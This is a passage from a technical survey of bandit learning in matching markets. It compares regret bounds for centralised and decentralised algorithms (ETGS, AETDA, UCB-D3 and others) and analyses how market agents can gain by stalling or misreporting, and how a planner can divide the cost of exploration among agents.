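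A planner who doesn't know Δ needs a much longer rotation. With T = 100,000 and Δ = 0.1, an agent typically needs about 27,600 samples of each arm, compared with the 2,487 used by the planner who knew Δ in the earlier market with two agents and two arms. In that market, the rotation would take up more than half of the rounds instead of 5%.

Kong and Li designed the algorithm for markets without a planner. The agents spend the first N rounds agreeing on an order. They all approach a1, which accepts one of them per round, and each agent's number is the round in which a1 accepted it. They then explore in blocks of 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. After each block comes a monitoring round, in which an agent that is ready takes the arm with its own number and the others sit out. Everyone can see who has matched with whom, so when all N agents have a match, they know that exploration is over. The regret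 bound is

Optimal stable regret of agent i ≤ (N + 192K log T / Δ² + log(192K log T / Δ²) + N² + 2NK) · μ(i, agent-optimal match)

The terms cover, in order, the numbering, the exploration, the monitoring rounds, the final run of Gale–Shapley and the small chance that an interval is wrong. A planner makes the numbering and monitoring rounds unnecessary because it can set the turns itself and ask the agents whether they are ready.

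### How one agent can keep everyone exploring

Kong and Li (2024), in *Improved Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility*, point out that this design can reward stalling. If an agent's optimal stable match is its least preferred arm, it can prevent exploration from ending by always reporting that it is not ready, and so keep getting its turn with arms it likes better.

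Take the earlier market where all three agents earn 0.9 from a1, 0.6 from a2 and 0.3 from a3 on average, and all three arms rank the agents p1, p2, p3, so that their stable matches are a1, a2 and a3 respectively. With T = 100,000, honest agents are ready after about 3,070 samples of each arm, or 9,210 rounds. The table compares each agent's total reward, ignoring chance:

| Agent | Per round in the rotation | Per round from its stable match | Total if all are honest | Total if p3 is never ready |
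|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 87,200 | 60,000 |
| p2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| p3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 32,800 | 60,000 |

By stalling, p3 nearly doubles its reward and lowers p1's. Both p3's gain and p1's loss grow in proportion to T. Kong and Li write that all the other agents suffer linear regret, but p2 loses nothing here because the rotation happens to be worth as much to it as its stable match.

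An agent gains by stalling whenever its average reward over all K arms is higher than its mean reward from its stable match, so the match need not be its worst arm. The planner cannot tell that the agent is lying, because it does not see the rewards, and an honest agent with two nearly equal arms would send the same reports.

### Learning one proposal at a time

Kong and Li address this with an algorithm called adaptively explore-then-deferred-acceptance (AETDA). Each agent looks for its favourite arm, proposes to it, and looks for the next best only if that arm rejects it. Gale–Shapley can therefore begin before agents have learned their whole rankings, and no agent has to wait for all the others to be ready.

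For each agent, the planner keeps an *available set*, which contains the arms that have not rejected it, and an *exploration status*, which is either exploring or settled. At the start, every arm is available to every agent and all the agents are exploring. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The planner sends each exploring agent to the next available arm in its rotation and each settled agent to its declared favourite.
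2. Each agent reports. If the interval of one available arm lies above the intervals of all its other available arms, the agent declares that arm its favourite. Otherwise it reports −1, which means that it does not know yet.
3. The planner marks every agent that has declared a favourite as settled.
4. For each agent and each of its available arms, the planner checks whether the arm would accept the agent in competition with those who have declared that arm. If not, the planner removes the arm from the agent's available set.
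5. If the removed arm was the agent's own declared favourite, the agent goes back to exploring the arms it has left.

In the rotation, each agent has a fixed turn with each arm, so exploring agents never compete for the same arm. An agent sits out the round if its turn falls on an arm that has been removed from its set. An exploring agent may still be assigned a settled agent's favourite arm. The arm then takes the explorer, because step 4 would already have removed the arm from the explorer's set if the arm preferred the settled agent. The settled agent gets nothing in that round.

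Suppose p3 again tries to stall in the market above. After about 9,210 rounds, p1 and p2 can tell that a1 is their favourite:

| Round | p1 reports | p2 reports | p3 reports | Available to p2 afterwards | Available to p3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,210 | a1 | a1 | −1 | a2, a3 | a2, a3 |
| 9,211 | a1 | a2 | −1 | a2, a3 | a3 |

Arm a1 prefers p1, so the planner removes a1 from the sets of both p2 and p3, even though p3 has not declared anything. A round later, p3 loses a2 in the same way. Stalling now hurts p3, because if it still reports −1, it gets a3 only on its turn, once every three rounds, and earns an average of 0.1 per round instead of the 0.3 it would earn by declaring a3.

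In this example p2 needed only one round of renewed exploration because it already had enough samples to tell a2 from a3. If a3 were worth 0.4 to p2 instead of 0.3, p2 would need about 6,900 samples each of a2 and a3 and would have to explore for another 11,500 rounds. It would sit out a third of those rounds, when its turn fell on a1. Meanwhile, an honest p3 would have declared a2 and would lose it to p2 every third round.

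### The price of the remedy

The regret guarantee is weaker than that of ETGS. Let C be the total capacity of the arms, meaning the number of agents they can take between them. Kong and Li's Theorem 2 requires N ≤ C and gives:

Optimal stable regret of agent i = O(N · min{N, K} · C · log T / Δ²)

Δ is now the smallest difference, across all agents, between neighbouring arms in an agent's ranking, counting only the arms from the top down to the one just below its optimal match. An agent that gets its first choice only has to tell that arm apart from the others, so a near-tie between its second and third choices no longer delays anyone.

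When each arm takes one agent, C equals K and N is at most K, so the bound becomes N²K log T / Δ². This is N² times the bound for ETGS, since both have a leading constant of 192. With 10 agents, the bound is 100 times as large. The more generous definition of Δ can offset this factor, but the new gap would have to be ten times as large as the old one.

Half of the 192 comes from the agent's own exploration and half from waiting. Once an agent has settled on a favourite arm, that arm is at least as good as its optimal match, so the agent has regret only when another agent that is still exploring takes the arm. Gale–Shapley can take up to N² steps, and the proof allows for a complete new search in each.

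The regret bounds are very cautious. In the example market, the bound for AETDA allows about 663,000 rounds of regret and the bound for ETGS about 73,700, but honest agents reach the stable matching after roughly 9,210 rounds under either algorithm. The samples from the first search are enough for all the later steps.

Kong, Wang and Li (2024) later proved a sharper bound for another algorithm that learns step by step, in *Improved Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*. But according to *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, that algorithm runs the first step of Gale–Shapley only when all the agents have identified their best arms. A single agent that never reported a best arm could therefore hold up everyone again.

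### What the incentive theorem covers

According to Theorem 3, if all the other agents follow AETDA, no single agent can improve its final matched arm by misreporting its favourite in some rounds. This result does not cover the rewards an agent collects before the final match, which made stalling worthwhile under ETGS.

The proof in the appendix considers two kinds of lie. First, an agent may declare an arm that is not its favourite. This is equivalent to submitting a false ranking to Gale–Shapley, which cannot get the agent a better final match, by a theorem of Dubins and Freedman. Second, an agent may know its favourite and still report −1. Kong and Li treat this as entering Gale–Shapley late, which does not change the final matching because the order in which agents propose does not affect it. For the same reason, the version of the algorithm in *Regret Analysis of Sleeping Competing Bandits*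 (2026) lets any unmatched agent propose next.

The second part of the argument does not cover how long the agent can delay or what it earns in the meantime. An agent that reports −1 keeps rotating through its available set. In the example, p3 could not gain from this because the other agents quickly took its good arms, but this outcome depends on how the arms rank the agents.

### Stalling can still pay

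Kong and Li do not discuss a case like the following, but it follows from their rules. The agents' mean rewards are:

| Agent | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| p2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| p3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Arm a1 ranks the agents p3, p1, p2, and arm a2 ranks them p2, p1, p3. The ranking of a3 does not matter. With T = 100,000, all three agents again know their favourites after about 9,210 rounds. If they report honestly, the next four rounds go like this:

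| Round | p1 declares | p2 declares | p3 declares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | a1 | a2 | a1 rejects p2 |
| 2 | a1 | a2 | a2 | a2 rejects p3 |
| 3 | a1 | a2 | a1 | a1 rejects p1 |
| 4 | a3 | a2 | a1 | No more rejections |

By round 4, p1 has also lost a2, which prefers p2. It is left with a3, its worst arm, and earns 0.3 per round from then on. The resulting matching is the only stable one.

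Suppose instead that p1 reports −1. Agent p2 declares a1 and p3 declares a2, and neither arm rejects anyone. Arm a1 prefers p1 to p2, and a2 prefers p1 to p3, so both arms stay available to p1. Agent p1 can keep rotating through all three arms and earn 0.6 per round. Over 100,000 rounds it earns 60,000 instead of about 32,800. Its gain grows in proportion to T, as p3's did under ETGS.

When p1 is honest, its declaration sets off a chain of rejections that ends with p1 losing a1. By never declaring a favourite, p1 prevents this chain and still gets to use the arms. This would be impossible in ordinary Gale–Shapley, where an agent that never proposes gets nothing.

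This is consistent with Theorem 3. If p1 stalls until shortly before the last round and then reports honestly, it ends up with a3, as the theorem requires, but by then it has collected almost all of the gain.

With these numbers, the other two agents lose nothing in the long run. Agent p2 gets a1 in two rounds out of three and nothing in the third, so it averages 0.6 per round, the same as it would get from a2. The same is true of p3 with its two best arms. But if a2 were worth 0.7 to p2, p2 would lose an average of 0.1 per round after it settled, and its regret would grow linearly.

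More generally, suppose that each arm takes one agent and the other agents have settled. A stalling agent then earns the sum of its mean rewards from the arms still available to it, divided by K. It gains from stalling in the long run if this is more than it would earn from its optimal match. No agent can gain this way when all the arms rank the agents in the same order, because the agents ranked above the staller take the same arms whatever the staller does, and its optimal match is the best arm they leave.

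An agent might not know that stalling is the better choice. In the example, p1 can see that it keeps getting turns with a1, but it cannot tell whether declaring a1 would bring it 0.9 or 0.3 per round unless it knows the others' preferences and the arms' rankings. Declaring is also hard to undo, because the planner never returns an arm to an agent's available set, and this alone might lead a cautious agent to stall.

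The planner who runs Gale–Shapley on UCB rankings in every round does better against p1 than AETDA does. Since p1 has only one stable match, its gain is at most of order log T, by Liu and colleagues' result. When p1 takes a1 under this planner, p2 moves on to a2 in the same round and displaces p3, which can then claim a1. Under AETDA, p2 waits for a1 instead, because a visit from an explorer does not count as a rejection.

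The planner could set a deadline for each search and require the agent to name a favourite when it expires. That would cap the gain from stalling, but it would also cut short the searches of honest agents with small gaps. With three arms and T = 100,000, a deadline of 10,000 rounds allows about 3,330 samples of each arm, which is typically enough only if the gap is at least 0.29. The planner would again need to know Δ to choose a good deadline.

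### Arms that take several agents

Many real markets are many-to-one, such as hospitals hiring doctors or universities admitting students. In the simplest model, arm j has a capacity C_j and a ranking of the individual agents, and it accepts its C_j highest-ranked applicants. Economists call such preferences *responsive*. The only change AETDA needs in this setting is that the planner treats each place as a separate arm when it arranges the rotation.

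Kong and Li also extend ETGS to these markets and call the extension explore-then-deferred-acceptance (ETDA). Agents explore in groups small enough to fit into any arm, so ETDA requires N to be at most K times the smallest capacity. For example, if three arms have capacities of 1, 5 and 6, only three agents can explore at a time, so ETDA could not run with 10 agents. AETDA could, because it only requires the total capacity to be at least N.

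Where both algorithms can run, ETDA again has the better bound, K log T / Δ², but is again vulnerable to stalling. With 6 agents and three arms of two places each, the bound for AETDA has a factor of 6 · 3 · 6 = 108, compared with 3 for ETDA, so it is 36 times as large if the gaps are equal. Kong and Li say that AETDA's bound is larger by a factor of NC. This is correct here and whenever there are no more arms than agents. If there are more arms than agents and each arm has one place, the factor is N², which is smaller than NC.

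An arm may also care about the combination of agents it gets. Kong and Li give an example, which they take from Roth and Sotomayor, of an arm a1 that ranks groups of agents in this order:

{p1, p2}, {p1, p3}, {p2, p3}, {p3}, {p2}, {p1}

If a1 can have only one agent, it prefers p3 to p1, but if it already has p2, it would rather add p1. No ranking of individual agents produces both choices. The preferences are still *substitutable*, which means that if an arm would choose an agent from a group of applicants, it would still choose that agent if others dropped out. An employer that wants a designer only if it can also hire a programmer does not have substitutable preferences.

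A second arm in the example, a2, accepts only p3 and would rather stay empty than take anyone else. A planner therefore can't let every agent sample every arm, which both ETDA and AETDA rely on. For these markets Kong and Li propose *online deferred acceptance* (ODA), which imitates Gale–Shapley with the arms proposing:

1. For each arm, the agents keep a list of those who have not yet turned it down.
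2. An agent rotates through the arms that would choose it from their full lists. Because preferences are substitutable, these arms also accept it when only some of the agents on the list turn up.
3. The agent drops an arm when its interval falls below that of another arm in the rotation.
4. When no agent has changed arms for two rounds in a row, they all update the lists, and an agent that has left an arm counts as having turned it down. The arm may then choose other agents in its place.

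Because the arms propose, the regret guarantee is only relative to each agent's pessimal match, the stable match it likes least. Kong and Li's Theorem 4 bounds this regret by O(NK log T / Δ²), where Δ is the smallest gap between an agent's pessimal match and any arm it likes less.

In return, as the lists get shorter, new arms choose the agent, and it gives up an arm only for one it likes better. Unless its confidence intervals are wrong, its final match is at least as good as every arm it has visited, so it gains nothing by stalling.

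Other lies can still help, because agents now receive the proposals. In the original three-agent market with arms proposing, p1 would get a2. If p1 rejected a2, a2 would propose to p2, who would give up a1 for it. Arm a1 would then propose to p3, who prefers a3, and finally to p1. Both p1 and p2 would end up with their favourites. The conference version of Kong and Li's *Improved Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility* includes a theorem that when one agent manipulates ODA in the way that is best for itself, all the other agents benefit too. A later revision omits this theorem.

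## How small can regret be, with a planner or without one?

Explore-then-Gale–Shapley (ETGS) keeps optimal regret to the order of K log T / Δ², and AETDA's bound can be N² times as large. Sankararaman, Basu and Sankararaman (2021), in *Dominate or Delete*, proved a limit on how far better algorithms could reduce such figures. In the worst case, an agent's regret must grow at least in proportion to

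max{N log T / Δ², K log T / Δ}

Δ is the smallest gap between any agent's stable match and a worse arm. The result covers every algorithm whose regret, in every market, grows more slowly than any power of T. The proof uses markets in which all the arms rank the agents in the same order, p1, p2, p3 and so on, and each agent's stable match is its favourite arm.

### Two unavoidable costs

The N log T / Δ² term comes from exploration by higher-ranked agents. In Sankararaman and colleagues' example, agents p1 to p_(j−1) each earn 1/2 on average from their favourite arm and 1/2 − Δ from every other arm. Agent p_j earns 1/2 on average from a_j and 1/4 from any other arm. None of the higher-ranked agents has a_j as its favourite, but each must try a_j at least about log T / (4Δ²) times to rule out that it is slightly better. Each try adds at least 1/4 to p_j's regret, so p_j's total regret is at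 least about (j − 1) log T / (16Δ²). With Δ = 0.05 and T = 100,000, this lower bound is about 1,150 for p5.

The K log T / Δ term comes from the agent's own sampling. Ruling out each arm that is worse by Δ adds regret on the order of log T / Δ, as it does for a lone learner. This is the only regret p1 incurs, because it never loses an arm to a rival.

The two terms are largest in different markets. Agent p_j loses 1/4 whenever a rival takes a_j because it has no good second choice. If it had many arms only Δ worse than a_j, its own sampling would add more regret, but when a rival took a_j, it could switch to one of those arms and lose only Δ.

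Sankararaman and colleagues state the theorem for decentralised algorithms, in which each agent chooses arms using only what it has observed. But their proof lets each choice depend on every agent's past choices and rewards, so it should apply to a planner too. In Xu and colleagues' result for two agents, regret also grows as 1/Δ² under a planner who sees all the rewards. Basu proved a separate lower bound for planners in 2025.

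The special market is a more serious limitation because the agents' favourite arms never conflict in it. Where they do conflict, some agents can have zero or negative regret, as the lowest-ranked agents did in earlier examples. Markets where different arms rank the agents differently might also be harder than this one, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they are.

### The best known guarantees

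*A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* distinguishes four definitions of Δ. Suppose one of three agents earns average rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.44 from five arms. Its optimal match is its second choice, and the other agents' gaps are all larger.

| Name used below | Δ is the smallest gap between | Δ here | 1/Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | The optimal match and the next arm below it | 0.3 | 11 |
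| Down to match | Neighbouring arms, from the top to the one just below the match | 0.1 | 100 |
| Top N + 1 | Neighbouring arms among the agent's N + 1 favourites | 0.05 | 400 |
| All arms | Any two arms | 0.01 | 10,000 |

The choice of definition alone can therefore change a bound by a factor of 900.

The bounds also assume different markets. Economists call a market a *serial dictatorship* when all the arms rank the agents alike. A weaker condition, *uniqueness consistency* or the α-condition, requires a single stable matching that remains the only one when matched pairs leave. Basu, Sankararaman and Sankararaman give bounds for these markets and for general ones in *Beyond log2(T) Regret for Decentralized Bandits in Matching Markets*.

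| Source | Order of the bound | Regret against | Market | Information | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, explore first | K log T / Δ² | Optimal match | Any | Planner who knows T and Δ | Match |
| Liu and colleagues, UCB rankings | NK log T / Δ² | Pessimal match | Any | Planner | All arms |
| Kong and colleagues, UCB rankings | N log T / Δ² + K log T / Δ | Only stable match | α-condition | Planner | Top N + 1 |
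| Kong and Li, AETDA | N²K log T / Δ² | Optimal match | Any | Planner | Down to match |
| Sankararaman and colleagues | NK log T / Δ² | Only stable match | Serial dictatorship | Own results | Match |
| *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* | N log T / Δ² + K log T / Δ | Only stable match | Serial dictatorship | Own results | All arms |
| Basu and colleagues | NK log T / Δ² | Only stable match | α-condition | Own results | Match |
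| Basu and colleagues | K (log T)^(1+ε) + 2^((1/Δ²)^(1/ε)) | Optimal match | Any | Own results | All arms |
| Liu, Ruan and colleagues | N⁵K² log² T / (ε^(N⁴) Δ²) | Pessimal match | Any | Everyone's matches | All arms |
| Kong and Li, ETGS | K log T / Δ² | Optimal match | Any | Everyone's matches | Top N + 1 |
| Kong and colleagues, step by step | N² log T / Δ² + K log T / Δ | Optimal match | Any | Own results | Down to match |

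Here ε depends on the algorithm's settings. Two of these bounds are far too large to be useful as estimates. With ε = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the constant in Basu and colleagues' bound for general markets is 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰ rounds. In the bound of Liu, Ruan and colleagues, even ε = 1/2 would add a factor of more than 10²⁴ with only three agents.

### Why the number of arms matters less than it seemed

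ETGS samples all the arms equally often, so even obviously poor arms get the log T / Δ² samples needed to tell the closest pair apart. *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* uses *elimination* instead. An agent rotates through its arms but drops an arm as soon as the arm's confidence interval lies entirely below another's, so an arm worse than the best by g gets only about log T / g² samples.

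If any two arms differ by at least Δ, an agent takes fewer than 2 log T / Δ² samples of inferior arms in total, ignoring constants, however many arms there are. The same sum appears in Liu and colleagues' bound for UCB rankings. With 100 arms spaced 0.01 apart, an agent needs at most about 20,000 log T samples instead of 1,000,000 log T. Other agents also benefit, because its exploration takes their matches less often.

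In the serial-dictatorship algorithm, p1 explores all the arms, p2 explores all except the one p1 is using, and so on down the ranking. If p1 tries p2's match, p2 may have to take p3's match, which forces p3 to go elsewhere. *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* shows that these chains of displacement do not multiply the regret, because only one agent can hold p3's match in any round and each chain starts with a single agent's ordinary exploration. Agent p_i loses its match in this way in at most 64(i − 1) log T / Δ² rounds.

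Kong and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 to markets where the arms disagree. The survey describes the procedure:

1. Each agent rotates through the arms and drops the poor ones, but keeps at least N so that the agents can continue to rotate without colliding.
2. When every agent has identified its favourite, they carry out one step of Gale–Shapley.
3. An agent whose proposal succeeds keeps its arm. A rejected agent looks for its next favourite.
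4. The agents repeat these steps until there are no more rejections.

Each step can add regret on the order of N log T / Δ², and the analysis allows for N steps, which gives the N² in the bound. With 5 agents, 100 arms and Δ = 0.1, the bound is 3,500 log T, compared with 10,000 log T for ETGS and 1,000 log T for the lower bound, ignoring constants and the differences in Δ. With 20 agents, it rises to 41,000 log T, while the ETGS bound stays at 10,000 log T. The new bound is lower than the ETGS bound when N² is smaller than K.

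### Where the upper and lower bounds meet

Under serial dictatorship, the best upper bound now matches the lower bound in its dependence on N, K and T. Kong and colleagues proved the same rate under the α-condition for a planner who runs Gale–Shapley on UCB rankings. They kept this algorithm as it was in the first paper on competing bandits and improved only the analysis.

According to the survey, the two bounds still define Δ differently. The serial-dictatorship proof adds up a regret term for each pair of agents, and the total stays near N log T / Δ² only if every two arms differ by at least Δ. In the lower bound, Δ is only the gap between a match and a worse arm, so the worse arms can be nearly tied with one another. With that definition, the same proof gives about N² log T / Δ².

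In general markets, the 1/Δ² term is multiplied by N² or K in the best upper bounds and by N in the lower bound. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of N or K/N, whichever is smaller, and they also differ in Δ. A better algorithm or a stronger lower bound might close this gap.

Researchers have made more progress on the separate goal of identifying a stable matching with as few samples as possible. For markets with one stable matching, *Optimal Algorithms for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (2025) gives an algorithm that matches the lower bound as the permitted chance of error approaches zero.

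### How agents coordinate without a planner

In a decentralised market, agents pick arms directly and get nothing when an arm rejects them. If every agent ran UCB and counted a rejection as a reward of zero, some would do badly. In an example from Sankararaman and colleagues, both arms prefer p1, which earns 1 from a1 and 1/2 from a2. Agent p2 earns 1 from a1 and a small amount ε from a2. Because p1 nearly always holds a1, p2 estimates a1's reward at about zero, only ε less than a2's. It therefore keeps trying a1, and its regret grows like log T / ε, which is 100 log T when ε = 0.01. Agent p2 could have avoided nearly all of this regret by not trying a1.

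Their own algorithm, UCB-D3, has agents tell each other which arms to avoid by colliding on purpose. It assumes serial dictatorship and works as follows:

1. All the agents try a1. The winner has rank 1, and the others move on to a2, where the winner has rank 2. They continue until every agent knows its rank.
2. The agents then learn in phases of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. In each phase, an agent runs UCB on the arms it has not set aside.
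3. After each phase, every agent takes the arm it has had most often in that phase as its estimated match.
4. Each agent except p1 takes a turn to try all K arms while the others stay on their estimated matches. Every rejection reveals an arm that a higher-ranked agent claims.
5. The agent sets those arms aside for the next phase only, so it can recover from a higher-ranked agent's early mistake.

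With 5 agents and 10 arms, this signalling takes 40 rounds after each phase. Over 100,000 rounds, it takes 640 rounds, or less than 1%.

*Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* reduces the signalling further. Agents send messages only when somebody's choice of arm has changed, and they send the arm's number in binary, using a collision or its absence for each digit. A planner would make these messages unnecessary. The total number of rounds they take does not depend on T, but the bound on it can be very large. For p5 in a market with 5 agents, 100 arms and Δ = 0.1, the bound is over two million rounds.

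ETGS and the algorithm of Liu, Ruan and colleagues require every agent to see who matched with whom in each round. On a labour platform, every employer would have to know whom its competitors had hired. Kong and Li suggested removing this requirement as future work. According to the survey, Zhang, Wang and Fang's algorithm achieves the same order of optimal regret as ETGS using signals that agents send through their own collisions.

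All these methods require agents to agree on a protocol in advance. The survey describes one exception, by Maheshwari, Sastry and Mazumdar, in which each agent treats its rivals as an unpredictable adversary and sends no signals. This method works only in some markets with a unique stable matching, and its regret bound includes a factor that can grow exponentially with N.

### Is a planner worth having?

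The survey objects that real markets rarely have a planner. Sankararaman and colleagues also give reasons not to want one: sharing information with a central platform risks a breach of privacy, the platform may not be transparent, and agents may send it untruthful reports.

A planner does not seem to improve the rate at which regret grows. Under serial dictatorship, the best regret bounds with and without a planner are of the same order. For markets where both sides learn, *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* adapts a centralised algorithm to a decentralised market with only a constant increase in regret.

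Sankararaman and colleagues compared UCB-D3 with a planner who runs Gale–Shapley on UCB rankings. They simulated markets with up to 10 agents and 15 arms, and averaged the results over 30 runs. UCB-D3 did slightly worse than the planner but much better than a decentralised version of explore-then-commit. We would expect it to do worse than the planner, because agents without a planner sometimes collide and get nothing. In the example behind the lower bound, p_j loses 1/2 if it collides at a_j, but only 1/4 if a planner gives a_j to another agent, because the planner can send p_j to a different arm.

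### Can agents gain by breaking the protocol?

Liu, Ruan and colleagues found that their decentralised algorithm is incentive compatible when all the arms share one ranking, but not in general. Their agents use the previous round's matches to predict which arms they can win. When the arms' rankings differ, an agent can exploit this, as in the earlier example where p3 picked a bad arm to stop p1 from trying for a1.

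A shared ranking prevents such tricks because an agent can never take an arm from a higher-ranked rival, so it cannot influence what that rival learns or does. Sankararaman and colleagues use this to show that UCB-D3 is approximately incentive compatible. An agent can beat its stable match only when a higher-ranked agent leaves a better arm free, which happens in at most about log T rounds. If the others follow the algorithm, an agent that deviates from it therefore gains at most on the order of log T in total expected reward.

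This guarantee limits how much a dishonest agent can gain, but not how much harm it can do. Suppose there are again 5 agents and 10 arms, and p1 occupies p2's best arm for the 10 rounds in which p2 checks which arms to avoid. Under the rules of UCB-D3, p2 then avoids that arm for the entire next phase, which may last 32,768 rounds. With a planner who runs Gale–Shapley in every round, p1 could keep p2 from that arm only while holding it, and would have to give up its own match for that time. Protecting agents from such brief sabotage may therefore be a better reason to have a planner than lowering regret.

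### Agents who arrive and leave

The decentralised protocols above also need all the agents to start together and keep the same count of rounds, but employers on a real platform join and leave whenever they like. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decentralized Bandits without Global Clock for Dynamic Matching Market*, first for markets where agents arrive at any time but never leave.

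A newcomer starts at a random arm and moves to the next arm after each successful match. If an arm rejects the newcomer, the newcomer keeps trying that arm for up to K more rounds. A rival that is only exploring will have moved on by then, so if the arm still rejects the newcomer, a higher-ranked agent must have settled there, and the newcomer gives up on that arm permanently. Giving up is safe because later arrivals can only make good arms harder to get. Optimal regret is at most on the order of K² log T / Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between any two arms for any agent. This is K times the usual rate for agents who start together.

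Departures are harder to handle, because an arm that was out of reach may become available and nobody announces it. Gao and colleagues' second algorithm has agents keep checking for such changes. It also allows the arms to learn their own preferences. Its regret is at most on the order of

K · T^(1−1/K) · (log T)^(2/K) / Δ²

This grows more slowly than T, but only slightly more slowly when there are many arms. With ten arms, the expression exceeds T until about 10¹³ rounds, even with Δ = 1. A planner would at least know which agents were present, and could immediately offer a departing agent's arm to the others.

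## Who pays for exploration, and can the cost be shared?

A planner who decides every match also decides who loses reward during exploration. If there are as many agents as arms and every agent must have an arm in every round, an agent can try a new arm only if the arm's usual holder moves to another one. As the earlier two-agent example showed, the displaced agent can lose far more than the one that is learning. With three or more agents, the planner can often rearrange the others in several ways, and different agents lose reward in each. Spare arms help because an agent can try one without displacing anyone.

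### How much exploration is unavoidable

Xu and colleagues calculate how much exploration a market needs and how a planner can divide its cost. Their market is a serial dictatorship, in which all the arms rank the agents in the same order (p1, p2, p3 and so on), and the planner knows this ranking. Rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, and the planner sees all of them.

An agent never needs to try an arm that a higher-ranked agent holds in the stable matching, because it could not keep that arm. As in the two-agent example, it must try every other arm at least about (2/Δ²) · log T times, where Δ is the gap between its stable match and that arm. This number is the arm's quota for that agent.

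The quota comes from the need to distinguish this market from a second one in which the arm is worth slightly more to the agent than its stable match, and nothing else differs. The two markets have different stable matchings, so a planner who does well in every market must tell them apart. Only samples of this agent with this arm help. Each provides about Δ²/2 units of evidence on average, and the planner needs about log T units.

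Filling all the quotas is also enough. If the planner could still confuse the true market with one that has a different stable matching, some agent would be the first in the ranking whose match differs. That agent would have to value its new arm at least Δ more than it really does, and the samples from that arm's quota already rule this out.

### The same quotas, different losers

The quotas determine what the planner must learn, but several schedules of matchings can fill them. In an example from Xu and colleagues, three agents have these mean rewards:

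| Agent | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| p2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| p3 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Each agent's stable match is its favourite, so p1 gets a1, p2 gets a2 and p3 gets a3. Agent p1 must try a2 about 200 log T times and a3 about 2 log T times. Agent p2 must try a3 about 200 log T times. Agent p3 has no quotas, because the other two hold both of the other arms. The planner can use five matchings to fill the quotas:

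| p1, p2, p3 get | Fills the quota of | Loss of p1 | Loss of p2 | Loss of p3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2, a1, a3 | p1 for a2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| a2, a3, a1 | p1 for a2 and p2 for a3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| a1, a3, a2 | p2 for a3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| a3, a1, a2 | p1 for a3 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| a3, a2, a1 | p1 for a3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One schedule fills both large quotas at once, using the second matching for 200 log T rounds and the last for 2 log T rounds. Agent p3 spends all of these rounds on its worst arm. Another schedule protects p3 by filling the large quotas separately. It uses the first and third matchings for 200 log T rounds each and the fourth for 2 log T rounds. Agent p2 then gives up its favourite arm twice as often as under the first schedule, and in half of those rounds it gets nothing.

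| Schedule | Regret of p1 / log T | Regret of p2 / log T | Regret of p3 / log T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large quotas together | 22 | 20 | 202 | 244 |
| Large quotas separately | 22 | 222 | 2.02 | 246.02 |

By these figures, p3's regret at T = 100,000 is about 2,330 under the first schedule and 23 under the second. Agent p1's regret is the same under both, because it can try only one arm at a time and rearranging the other agents doesn't change what it loses.

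The planner can also mix the two schedules. Each unit of regret that p2 takes on reduces p3's regret by 0.99 units. If the planner divides the regret equally, p2 and p3 each have about 111 log T, and the total is only 0.4% higher than the minimum.

A planner who minimises only the total regret would instead fill the large quotas together, leaving p3 with 83% of it. Giving p3 more weight does not produce an equal division, because as soon as p3's regret counts for slightly more than p2's, the best schedule jumps to the other extreme. Xu and colleagues therefore let the planner set a separate target for the division. Their planner estimates the gaps, computes a schedule that fills the quotas and approaches the target, and, once the evidence is strong enough, returns to the matching that looks stable. They prove that such planners can achieve every division of regret that any good planner could.

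That result describes regret only for very large T. In simulations with ten million rounds, a practical version of the algorithm, set to minimise total regret, typically ended about 46% above the theoretical minimum.

### What happens if the agents choose

Running Gale–Shapley on UCB rankings produces a schedule close to the worst one for p3. When p1 tries a2, p2 takes a3, which is worth 0.9 to it, over a1, which is worth nothing, and p3 is left with a1. Xu and colleagues simulated such a planner, and the three agents' average regrets were 27.8, 32.9 and 252.4 times a factor slightly larger than log T.

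The planner has to match p2 with a1 to protect p3, even though p2 and a3 would both rather be matched with each other. A planner who only runs Gale–Shapley on honest rankings cannot do this, so sharing the losses from exploration requires the power to override the agents' wishes.

It also requires information that rankings do not contain. The planner in this model observes the rewards directly, so the main results do not deal with misreporting. But suppose the planner had to ask the agents for their estimates and weighted p3's regret 10% more than the others'. If everyone were honest, it would choose the schedule that protects p3. Agent p2 could instead claim that a1 is worth −1 to it rather than 0. Sending p2 to a1 would then seem to add too much regret, so the planner would fill the large quotas together and p2's regret would fall from 222 log T to 20 log T. The planner would have little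 reason to check the claim, because p2 has no quota for a1.

The gain is only of order log T, unlike the gain from stalling, but it removes over 90% of p2's regret and shifts nearly all of it to p3.

The exact description of how regret can be divided among the agents holds only when they all have different favourite arms. In that case they have no conflict once they know their preferences, so all regret comes from learning. If several agents want the same arm, the quotas still apply, but an agent may gain from a rival's exploration, and Xu and colleagues do not work out which divisions of regret are possible.

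### Why both sides cannot reach their best stable match

Cen and Shah (2022), in *Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners*, ask whether payments could give everybody a good outcome. In their model the arms have values and learn them too, so the arms also have regret. All participants report UCB scores for their possible partners, and the planner runs Gale–Shapley in every round. The planner has four aims:

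- **Stability:** the matching in each round is stable under the current reports.
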